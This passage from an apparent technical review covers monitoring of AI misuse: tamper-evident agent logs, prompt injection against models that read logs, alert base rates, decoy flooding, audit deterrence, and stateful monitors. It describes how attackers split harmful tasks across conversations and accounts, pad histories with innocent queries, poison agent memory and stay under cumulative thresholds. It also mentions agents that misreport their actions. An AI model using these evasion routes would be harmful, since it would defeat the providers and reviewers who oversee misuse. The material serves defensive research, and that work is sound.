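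A chain that sits entirely on one machine offers little protection from whoever controls the machine. But if the latest fingerprint is also kept elsewhere, that small record is enough to protect everything before it. It also reveals when an intruder has cut entries off the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the latest fingerprint at intervals or stores it with a separate trusted service. The longer the interval, the more recent history an intruder can rewrite unnoticed. The paper suggests storing it there after every privileged action where the risk is high, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

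### Keys that the logger erases

Another way to protect old entries is to make the logger unable to forge them. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a method for sensitive logs on a machine that an attacker may later capture. The logger attaches to each entry a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. It then derives the next key from the current one and erases the current one:

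k_(i+1) = F(k_i)

F is a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An intruder who takes over the machine at entry 500 finds key 500 and can forge entries from then on. But key 499 has been deleted, and the intruder can't recover it from key 500, so an altered entry 499 will carry an invalid tag. An auditor who has held the starting key elsewhere since the beginning can derive all the later keys and check every tag. The protection fails if an old key survives somewhere the intruder can reach, such as a backup.

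Kelsey's own caveat is that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H.'s 2006 mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote*). The method was designed for a machine that records accurately until an outsider captures it, so it suits a deployer that gets hacked but not a firm that decides from the outset to record something false.

### Merkle trees

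Checking a hash chain requires recomputing it step by step, which is slow for a long log, and anyone who checks the content has to see all of it. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The logger hashes each entry to get its fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint, the root, is left. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a four-entry log, the logger provides entry 3, the fingerprint of entry 4, and the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. The checker computes a root from these and compares it with the log's root.

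Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A regulator could verify the record of one incident this way without reading anyone else's conversations.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) applies Merkle trees to an untrusted logger. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that particular entries are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the version it showed them earlier. The prototype handled more than 1,750 events and more than 8,000 audits per second, so speed was not a serious obstacle even then. The method depends on auditors actually issuing the challenges.

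### Recording beyond the reach of the agent and the firm

An agent should not write its own log. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write each record to a store the agent can't modify, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness should also match each tool result to the call that produced it, rather than rely on any statement of origin inside the result. In a study they cite, a check relied on such statements, and one planted line made it miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

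This protects the log from a compromised agent but not from the firm, which controls the harness. Shah and Kathrotia say their design does not address an operator who can rewrite the store. To cover that case, someone else has to hold a copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage enough for internal audit. Two companies that trust the same auditor or time-stamping service can deposit their log fingerprints with it. A public blockchain is worth the trouble only if the parties have not agreed on a third party to trust. Everyone sees the same fingerprints on the blockchain, so a firm can't show one history to a regulator and another to a customer.

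Their system adds only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events costs $2.30 if each fingerprint covers a batch of 100. In tests on synthetic data, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering. This was expected from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that the code was written correctly.

If a firm destroys a record, an outside party that holds only its fingerprint can prove that the record existed but not what it contained. The outside party therefore needs the content as well, probably in encrypted form, if the firm would rather keep an incident quiet. The *Agent Flight Recorder* design gives every event its own key, so a firm can let an investigator read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the design relies on the firm to hand over the keys.

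In ordinary chats, users edit old prompts, regenerate answers and delete conversations, and a plain hash chain can't distinguish these changes from tampering. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts, allows for branches and treats a deletion as a change in the account's state. A provider could use the same approach to erase a conversation at the customer's request while keeping proof of the erasure.

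### What an intact log leaves open

An intact chain with a fingerprint stored elsewhere shows that nobody has changed the entries since the fingerprint was recorded, but not that the entries were true. Anthropic's logs correctly recorded that requests came from Moonshot's proxy accounts. Sealing those logs would have preserved the proxies' names without identifying Moonshot.

It also doesn't show that every event was logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an attacker could exploit this gap by steering the agent onto an unlogged channel, tricking a model that fills in part of the record into leaving something out, or overflowing the log's buffer. They regard the first and last of these attacks as unsolved.

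Comparing counts from two systems can reveal some missing records. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events that the client software sent with those that the analytics system received. Similarly, if an agent's email tool has recorded 212 messages and the mail server has handled 214, two are missing from the tool's record. This works only where two separate systems record the same event. If the agent finds a route that neither system records, the counts still match. If it gets into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, part of the evidence is in logs that the developer doesn't hold. A safer approach is to make a gateway that records everything the agent's only connection to outside systems, though that is hard to guarantee for an agent with broad access.

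### When a language model reads the log

Providers increasingly use language models to review logs, and adversaries write part of what those models read. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on automated investigation of cloud intrusions, notes that clients choose file names, request details and the labels that identify their software. An accurate log records that text word for word. If the model mistakes any of it for an instruction, it may adopt the attacker's version of events in its report, search outside the scope of the investigation, or give an analyst invented evidence. The analyst may well believe that evidence because the rest of the report is accurate. Usage logs are more exposed to this than server logs because customers write whole prompts rather than a few short fields.

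Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which an agent followed planted instructions in about a quarter of cases. They also cite an attack closer to log review, in which crafted requests put misleading messages into a computer system's monitoring data. AI agents managing the system acted on the messages and compromised it. Cleaning the data according to its known structure blocked this attack without harming normal performance.

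That result supports using structured fields. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI for running networks and IT systems, describes pipelines that turn free text into structured events before any analysis. The model then receives an event type, a time and an account number, which leaves an attacker little room to write anything persuasive. This helps less with usage logs, because the text of a prompt is often the evidence.

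When the model must read a customer's text, the surrounding system can still separate data from instructions. It can label the text as material to examine, have the model fill in a fixed form, and leave the decision about an alert to an ordinary program. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a similar approach for security operations. Its system gives the model a structured incident instead of a raw alert, screens inputs and outputs, and translates the model's advice into a command from a fixed list. An attacker may still sway the model's judgement, but can then cause only a wrong answer on the form or a wrong choice from the list.

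A second reader, either a person or a different model, can catch some of those wrong answers. Every claim in a summary must cite specific log lines and times so that the second reader can check it against the original. The sample should include conversations that the monitoring model cleared, because a successful attack usually ends in a clearance. A second model provides less protection if the same text can fool both. Shah and Kathrotia also store the prompt and output of every model-based check, which helps investigators discover later that a checker was misled but doesn't prevent it.

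### Legal duties and the six-month minimum

According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime and require the logs to be kept for at least six months. The articles don't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a deployer could comply with a log that is of little use for reconstructing an agent's actions.

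The duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. On paper, a provider may have to explain an incident more than a year before this law requires it to keep the logs it would need to do so, although it is unclear how much force the reporting duty has while the high-risk requirements are suspended.

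A six-month retention period can also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that it may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps. Suppose an agent reads a manipulated web page in January, saves a hidden instruction from it to memory, and acts on the instruction in September. If the deployer deletes logs after six months, the January entries will be gone, and investigators can see that the instruction came from memory but not how it got there. The mechanism is realistic. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent stored instructions from one manipulated product page and later recalled them on other websites.

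Companies may keep logs for even less time where the law sets no minimum. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. They recommend a similar pattern, with longer retention where agents handle money, accounts or weapon-related content. But a company that extends retention only after detecting a violation still deletes the logs of violations it missed.

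Keeping everything for years would be expensive and intrusive. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million agent runs a day, with a thousand records each, would produce about half a terabyte of audit records daily, not counting stored content, and screenshots would add far more. They propose instead that the harness keep any part of a session that has gone into the agent's lasting memory for as long as that memory exists. In the example, the January page would still be on file in September, even if the deployer had deleted the rest of January's log.

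## Setting alert thresholds when incidents are rare

Even with a complete log, a provider must choose the score at which its detector raises an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more incidents but flags more harmless users. Because incidents are rare, almost all alerts can be for harmless users even when the detector does well in tests.

### The base-rate calculation

Precision, the share of alerts that are real incidents, depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Bayes' rule gives

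precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both real and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of these. Even a 1% false positive rate produces 9,999 false alerts, because it applies to 999,900 harmless conversations. Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, so reviewers must read about 112 alerts for each real case.

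Better recall barely improves precision, since even a detector that caught all 100 harmful conversations would have a precision of only 1.0%. For half of the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to 90 a day, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,110.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this calculation to software that detects break-ins on computer systems. Its example site produced 1,000,000 log records a day and had two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. With perfect recall, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a precision of 66%. Lowering recall to 70% would still leave precision at 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce precision to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting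 factor for such systems, and he doubted that some types could get the rate low enough.

*CT0* (2026), which describes a security model, illustrates the trade-off on a public benchmark. At one threshold, its fast classifier caught 88.9% of harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold raised these rates to 95.5% and 16.2%. For the provider above, the lower threshold would find six or seven more harmful conversations and add about 95,000 false alerts each day. The classifier should do better on ordinary traffic, because the benchmark's harmless requests resemble attacks. The benchmark also had only 210 harmless requests, far too few to measure a false-alert rate of 0.009%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester needs about 33,000 harmless cases with no false alerts.

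The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) comes much closer to the required rate. A small probe checks every query to Claude and passes about 5.5% of them to a slower classifier. During a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. At 0.05%, a million queries would produce 500 flags, and if 90 of those were harmful, precision would be 18%. The 0.05% includes any queries that deserved refusal, so it is not a false positive rate.

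A second stage doesn't always help this much. When *CT0* sent its uncertain cases to a second model, recall was 94.4% and the false positive rate was 14.8%, close to what the lower threshold achieved alone.

### What too many alerts do to reviewers

The best real-world figures come from conventional computer security. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, covers 115 million network alerts collected by a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although an automatic system handled some of them from 2020. Only about 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, and four of the 11 successful attacks in those years were undetectable from the network alerts. The centre's network is unusually open, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

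Nearly half of the alerts (49%) were what security staff call benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly matched the activity but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The 21 practitioners in the main study of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic) also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

Detectors of AI misuse will probably also flag legitimate users whose requests resemble an attacker's. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, asks an AI model for much the same help as a criminal would. A classifier that gets better at recognising attack techniques will therefore flag the tester more reliably. Telling the two apart requires context, such as the tester's contract with the company, which the prompts may not mention.

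*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on how security teams deal with alerts. Overloaded analysts suppress whole types of alert with blanket rules, skim the queue by severity, and rely too much on the severity scores their tools assign. An adversary who learns these habits can try to trigger only the alerts that analysts suppress or skip. Axelsson had expected analysts to start ignoring alarms well before half of them were false, but his evidence came from places such as power stations and paper mills because nobody had tested this in computer security.

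Reported results for some systems in the survey are very good, including one with a recall of 99.6% and a false positive rate of 0.001% on the most critical class of alerts. However, some of the people who wrote the survey had worked on that system, and they tested it at a single organisation with data that outsiders can't check. Of the 87 core studies, only nine used real alert data or live operations, and very few tested against an adversary who adapts to the system. The survey is therefore much better evidence about ordinary alert overload than about overload that someone causes on purpose.

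### Flooding the queue

Suppose the provider's staff can review 500 alerts a day. With 10,089 alerts in random order, they review 5.0% of them and reach four or five of the 90 real cases. If an adversary adds 5,000 decoy conversations, the queue grows to 15,089, the share reviewed drops to 3.3%, and the staff reach about three real cases.

The damage is modest only because the queue was already far too long. Decoys do more damage when the detector is better. A detector with 50% precision raises 180 alerts a day, 90 of them real, and the staff can read them all. If the same 5,000 decoys trigger this detector, the staff reach only about nine of the 90 real cases. A low false positive rate on ordinary traffic does not protect a detector against traffic designed to trigger it.

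*RADAMS* (2021), a strategy for managing analysts' attention, calls this kind of attack "informational denial-of-service". *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models it as a contest between two budgets. In one case from its proofs, the attacker adds 2,400 alerts an hour for 14 hours, 33,600 in total. The defender has enough reserve capacity for 28,800 extra alerts, uses all of it, and still has 4,210 alerts waiting. The outcome therefore depends on the cost of producing a decoy relative to the cost of reviewing one. An adversary with a script and a few cheap accounts can usually produce decoys for much less than the provider spends on reviewers, unless the provider changes what reviewers have to read.

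If the 5,000 decoys come from 50 accounts, grouping them by account leaves 50 cases to review. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, a system that cut analysts' workload by about 90% by grouping similar sequences of events so that analysts could judge whole groups. It is vulnerable in theory to an attacker who injects events. An adversary can also hide a real incident among its own decoys and hope that the reviewer closes the group after reading two or three items. Reviewers should therefore read the most serious item in each group before closing it.

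Limits per source work in a similar way. The provider might allow each account, payment method or network address no more than three places a day in the queue. An adversary then needs far more accounts to fill it. The limit should apply only to the queue, and the provider should keep the remaining alerts as evidence. Otherwise an adversary could use up its three places on decoys, and any alerts it triggered later that day would be lost.

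Reviewing alerts by severity puts the most dangerous cases first, but a strict order is easy to exploit. If reviewers can handle 500 alerts a day and finish every top-severity alert before looking at anything else, 500 decoys in that class use up the whole day. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticises an early model of alert review for assuming such an order, and describes a later one that sets a maximum budget for each type of alert. With 250 reviews a day for the top class, 200 for the rest and 50 for random checks, decoys in the top class can take up no more than half the day. They can still crowd out real cases in that class, so it also needs grouping and source limits.

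The 50 random checks are drawn from alerts that the other rules would leave unread, so an adversary who has worked out the priorities can't be sure of not being checked. At the original precision of 0.9%, the checks would find a real case about every other day.

### Random audits as an inspection game

A provider can also audit conversations at random, but this is a very poor way to find incidents. In the example, the detector misses ten harmful conversations a day, and randomly checking 50 unflagged conversations a day would find one about every five years. The better reason for random audits is that they may deter misuse.

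*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), a paper on database auditing, models the problem as a game. An auditor with a limited budget chooses what to check, and potential violators weigh what they would gain against the likelihood and consequences of detection. In the simplest version, someone gains G from misuse if nobody audits them and loses L if they are caught. If the probability of an audit is p, the expected result is

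(1 − p)·G − p·L

This is zero or less when p is at least G/(G + L), and at that point misuse no longer pays.

If the loss from getting caught is nine times the gain from misuse (L = 9G), auditing 10% is enough. A firm that would lose a company-wide account and its reputation may be in this position. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain (L = 0.25G), the provider has to audit 80%. This is closer to the position of someone who buys accounts in bulk and would lose little more than the price of another account if banned.

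Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that an audit always recognises misuse and stops it in time. If reviewers recognise it only half the time, the required audit rates double to 20% and 160%, and the second is impossible. If the audit comes after the user has received the answer, the user keeps the gain and the condition becomes p ≥ G/L. The required rate is then about 11% in the first case, while in the second no audit rate is high enough to deter misuse.

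Limited audit capacity also weakens deterrence. If the million conversations come from 200,000 accounts, 500 audits a day cover 0.25% of them, which deters only people who would lose at least 399 times what they stood to gain. A provider would do better to concentrate its audits, for example on accounts with access to the most dangerous capabilities. If there were 5,000 of these, 500 audits a day would cover 10% of them. The provider could also increase the loss L by checking identities or making new accounts wait for those capabilities, so that a banned account is slow and expensive to replace.

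An operator with many accounts is more exposed to random audits. If each of 50 accounts has a 2% chance of an audit, the chance that at least one is audited is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. This exposure helps the provider only if it can link the audited account to the other 49, in which case the operator could lose them all. Otherwise, the operator will on average have one account audited, lose it if the reviewer spots the misuse, and buy another.

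### Running totals of weak evidence

Combining evidence from several of an account's conversations can give much better precision than judging each conversation separately. Suppose that each of the 200,000 accounts has five conversations a day, that all 100 harmful conversations come from 20 accounts, and that the provider raises an alert only when the detector flags at least three of an account's five. If the detector's errors were independent, this rule would catch nearly all of the 20 accounts and flag about two harmless ones. But errors are correlated within an account, since the penetration tester may trip the detector in every conversation. The number of false alerts therefore depends largely on how many such users the provider has.

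A running total takes this further by counting evidence that is too weak to flag any single conversation. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a standard method called CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, to detect attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. A model estimates the risk r_t of each turn, and the system converts this to log-odds, Λ_t = ln(r_t/(1 − r_t)). It then updates a total:

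S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ)

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit A. A provider could keep the same kind of total for each account, with one risk estimate per conversation.

Suppose harmless conversations typically have an estimated risk of 1%, so κ is about −4.6, and the alarm threshold A is 10. A conversation with an estimated risk of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2, so it adds 2.4 to the running total. After five such conversations in a row, the total reaches 12 and raises an alarm. A fixed threshold of 50% would never flag these conversations, however many there were.

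An adversary who knows the rule can stay just below the limit, but doing so slows the misuse. In this example, an innocent conversation with an estimated risk of 0.1% takes 2.3 off the total. An adversary could therefore carry on for a long time by following each suspicious conversation with an innocent one. A provider can prevent this by letting the total fall only as time passes, say by 0.5 a day.

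| Rule | How an adversary stays below it | How much misuse that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 50% | Keeps the estimated risk of each conversation at 10% | No limit on the number |
| Running total that innocent conversations reduce | Adds an innocent conversation after each suspicious one | Up to about half of all conversations |
| Running total that falls by 0.5 a day | Waits | Four at once, then about one every five days for each account |

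Under the last rule, a busy but harmless account may slowly reach the limit. Heavy users have more conversations in which the detector can make small mistakes, and innocent conversations no longer cancel those mistakes out. The rule also restricts each account separately, so someone with 50 unlinked accounts could still have about ten suspicious conversations a day.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) finds the same principle in several fields, that evidence should be summed rather than averaged. An adversary could lower an average by mixing five suspicious conversations with 95 ordinary ones. The paper's examples include risk-based alerting, a commercial method that adds up risk points for each user or machine. According to Ndichu and colleagues, product documentation reports far fewer alerts with this method, but there is little peer-reviewed evidence.

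A running total of estimated risk doesn't tend to rise if an adversary's conversations score the same as everyone else's. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) tests whether a running total can recover attacks that unfold slowly, using an existing detector without retraining it. Its monitor has no calibrated false alarm rate, so a provider would need to measure how often it flags harmless users before using it. CUSUM provably detects a change as quickly as possible for a given false alarm rate, but the proof assumes that scores follow a fixed pattern after the change, and an adversary can choose the pattern.

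### What false positives cost

A provider can tolerate many false alerts if an alert leads only to a review, but a ban needs stronger evidence. If wrongly banning a harmless account does harm C and leaving a harmful one open does harm M, a ban is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above C/(C + M). If M is 20 times C, that probability is about 5%. With a precision of 0.9%, banning on the alert alone would make sense only if a missed case were at least 111 times as harmful as a wrongful ban. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise.

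Anthropic publishes some figures on bans and appeals in its Transparency Hub. The first column comes from the August 2025 version (Anthropic, 2025) and the second from the July 2026 version (Anthropic, 2026).

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 3% | about 11% |

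The 2026 figure works out at about 230 overturned bans a day, but it doesn't give a false positive rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and some successful appeals may have nothing to do with a detector. The two columns may also count different things, since the 2026 page says users can be banned for breaching the terms of service or for using the service from unsupported regions, while the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy. The higher success rate of appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that different kinds of users were appealing.

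Security researchers are especially likely to set off false alarms, because their legitimate work resembles an attack. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức reports a complaint from a researcher known as log4j, who says that OpenAI disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had earlier posted about taking control of a Samsung television to find out what data it collected, and denies having used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the ban, and someone banned for good reason might make the same complaint. Even if the complaint is accurate, one case can't show how often researchers set off false alarms, and Anthropic's figures don't list researchers separately.

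Users notice a ban, but if a provider silently gives them a weaker answer, they may not realise there is anything to appeal against. After a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Legitimate researchers who receive such a notice can object or use another tool, but adversaries can learn from it too.

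## Linking evidence across sessions and accounts

A running total of evidence works only if the provider knows which conversations to add together. If an operator divides a harmful task among 50 accounts, each account's total will be small, especially if each part looks like ordinary work. Detecting this distributed misuse requires stateful monitoring, which keeps evidence from earlier sessions and other accounts and evaluates it together.

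### Why one conversation is not enough

Suppose a fraudster applying for remote jobs under a false name asks a model for a cover letter in one conversation and for answers to interview questions in another. Honest applicants make the same requests, so a detector that scores one conversation at a time can't distinguish them from the fraudster, however good its classifier. Any threshold low enough to flag the fraudster also flags the honest applicants. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report places "a meaningful share of threat activity" in this grey zone, where a request to translate a text or build a website may be innocent or abusive depending on its context.

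In terms of probability, what a conversation x tells the detector is the ratio P(x | misuse) / P(x | harmless use). For the cover letter this ratio is close to 1, which means that it is evidence of nothing. For several conversations together the relevant ratio is

P(x_1, …, x_n | one operator) / P(x_1, …, x_n | unrelated users)

and this can be large even when every conversation looks ordinary. One new account that asks about part of a small company's network is unremarkable. Four new accounts that ask about four different parts of it within an hour are hard to explain by chance.

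The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 relied on this weakness. A suspected state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), software outside Claude split the operation into small tasks that looked like innocent defensive security work, and Anthropic recognised the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. It then banned the accounts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic's report doesn't specify how the group distributed its activity across identities. The case is therefore firm evidence of misuse spread over sessions but weaker evidence of misuse spread over many accounts. By September 2026 Anthropic was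 finding the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train its own model. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 requests with a particular extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. That is an average of about four requests per user over two days, so a limit on suspicious requests per account would have had to be very strict to stop them. OpenAI then found related patterns across more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted this cluster by 28 July. In one variant, the operators carried encrypted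 reasoning from one conversation into another, so that neither conversation contained the whole attack.

Without linking accounts, a provider can do more against the extraction campaign than against the espionage campaign. Once OpenAI knew the extraction pattern, it could look for it in single requests and repair the weakness behind it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports that automated attackers recovered earlier reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts under its original safeguards, and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2%. The espionage case had no such flaw to repair, because helping people test their own defences is a legitimate use of the model. OpenAI still investigates coordinated campaigns after the repairs, and it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno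 de sus modelos* (2026) reports.

### Keeping a history for each user

The simplest kind of stateful monitoring keeps a history for each account. To test it, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first needed harmful tasks that would show whether splitting a task helps an attacker. Existing test questions were unsuitable because models rarely refused them, so an attacker had little reason to split a task. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of one leading set of questions about dangerous knowledge.

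The paper first titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* describes how to make harder questions. A model rewrote existing multiple-choice questions to be more harmful. The researchers kept a question only if several strong models that rarely refuse agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

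The attacker in the test has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. The weak model splits the question into harmless-looking parts, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers. The researchers measure the benefit as "misuse uplift",

Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of questions answered correctly with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share that the weak model gets right alone, which on these questions is close to guessing. The table gives r_attack for four strong models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer something it would normally refuse.

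| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting a request into pieces helped most against GPT-5, which almost never answered harmful requests directly and was also the hardest model to jailbreak. A provider that gets better at refusing harmful requests should therefore expect a larger share of the remaining misuse to be split this way. But the test used fifty multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a real weapons project, and models from 2025 or earlier.

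The pieces were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The researchers report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, reached 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the split questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, its scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless items were split questions on similar subjects, so this test was harder than detecting the pieces in everyday traffic.

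The researchers then tried judging users rather than prompts. A detector that reads only a user's most recent queries, up to about 100, fails once the attacker adds enough innocent queries to push the harmful ones out of range. Just Security reports that the proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts used a similar tactic, deliberately mixing unrelated requests into its traffic to make patterns harder to identify.

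A better design keeps the 30 most suspicious queries from the user's whole history, which innocent queries can't displace, and has a model judge them together. With this buffer, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for a general-purpose model, Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the specially trained Llama Guard. Reasoning over the collected queries seems to matter more than skill at scoring each one. Padding with innocent queries still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier. One likely reason is that the 30 most suspicious queries from a harmless but busy user can look quite bad together.

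All of this assumes that the provider can trace an attacker's queries to one stable identity. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts, but argue that doing so costs money and may create new anomalies. That is probably right for an individual, but these obstacles are a weaker defence against an organised campaign, as the 15,000 users in OpenAI's case suggest. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned distillation accounts, others replaced them within hours.

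### Linking accounts by what they ask

The 2026 paper, which Davis Brown also led, links conversations by similarity of meaning instead of assuming a stable identity. To test their monitor, the researchers first built an attack in which one model is given the whole objective and sends narrow tasks, described as ordinary engineering, to a stronger model in fresh conversations. The coordinating model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten difficult hacking exercises alone, but 37% to 40% when gpt-5.2 carried out the tasks. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught only 20% of the distributed attacks, but nearly every attack split up within one conversation. It also reacted late, often when the exploit was practically complete.

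(An appendix to the paper shows that GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved 90% of the same ten exercises without help. An attacker who can run a model like that has less need of a guarded one, and so may never appear in its provider's logs.)

The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score s_t between 0 and 1.
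2. **Embed.** An embedding model converts the same text into a list of numbers, e_t, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Assign.** The system compares e_t with the centre c_j of every existing cluster and finds the closest, j* = argmax_j ⟨e_t, c_j⟩. If even that similarity is below a set limit, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest one and shifts its centre slightly. Clusters that keep attracting the same conversations merge.
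4. **Collect.** The cluster stores the text and its score, removes duplicates, and sorts the entries by suspicion.
5. **Escalate.** If the new request scores fairly high, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a second language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to allow it.

In the last step, the system adds up the k highest scores in the cluster. It triggers a review if the sum exceeds a limit set on separate data and at least k entries score above a minimum. Suppose k is 5, the limit is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.3. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, add up to 2.25 and trigger a review, although none would have done so alone. A thousand harmless requests scoring 0.05 would not trigger one, because only the top five count, whereas heavy use can slowly push a per-account running total over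 its limit.

The second model is instructed to treat everything it reads as untrusted and to give more weight to patterns repeated across sessions than to those repeated within one session.

The clusters mainly make the comparison faster. Clio regroups stored conversations in batches, which is fine for a periodic review but too slow for deciding whether to answer a request. Regrouping N conversations takes on the order of N² comparisons. Comparing a new request with every earlier one takes N, and comparing it with M cluster centres takes M. With a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, that is 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. In the tests, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the standard monitor. The remaining 1%, mostly requests that went to the second model, were delayed.

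### Results, and how far they carry

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid 50 distributed attack tasks in harmless sessions from public collections of coding-agent and web-chat traffic. They ran the test with 10 and 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and repeated it five times with new samples. The standard and stateful monitors used the same small model, gpt-4.1-mini, as judge.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
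|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a looser setting with 100 times the traffic, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. By the paper's measure of delay, the stateful monitor reacted after 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor at a setting that caught 68.3% of campaigns. In a cyberattack, reacting about a third fewer steps in can mean stopping an intruder before they take everything in the system.

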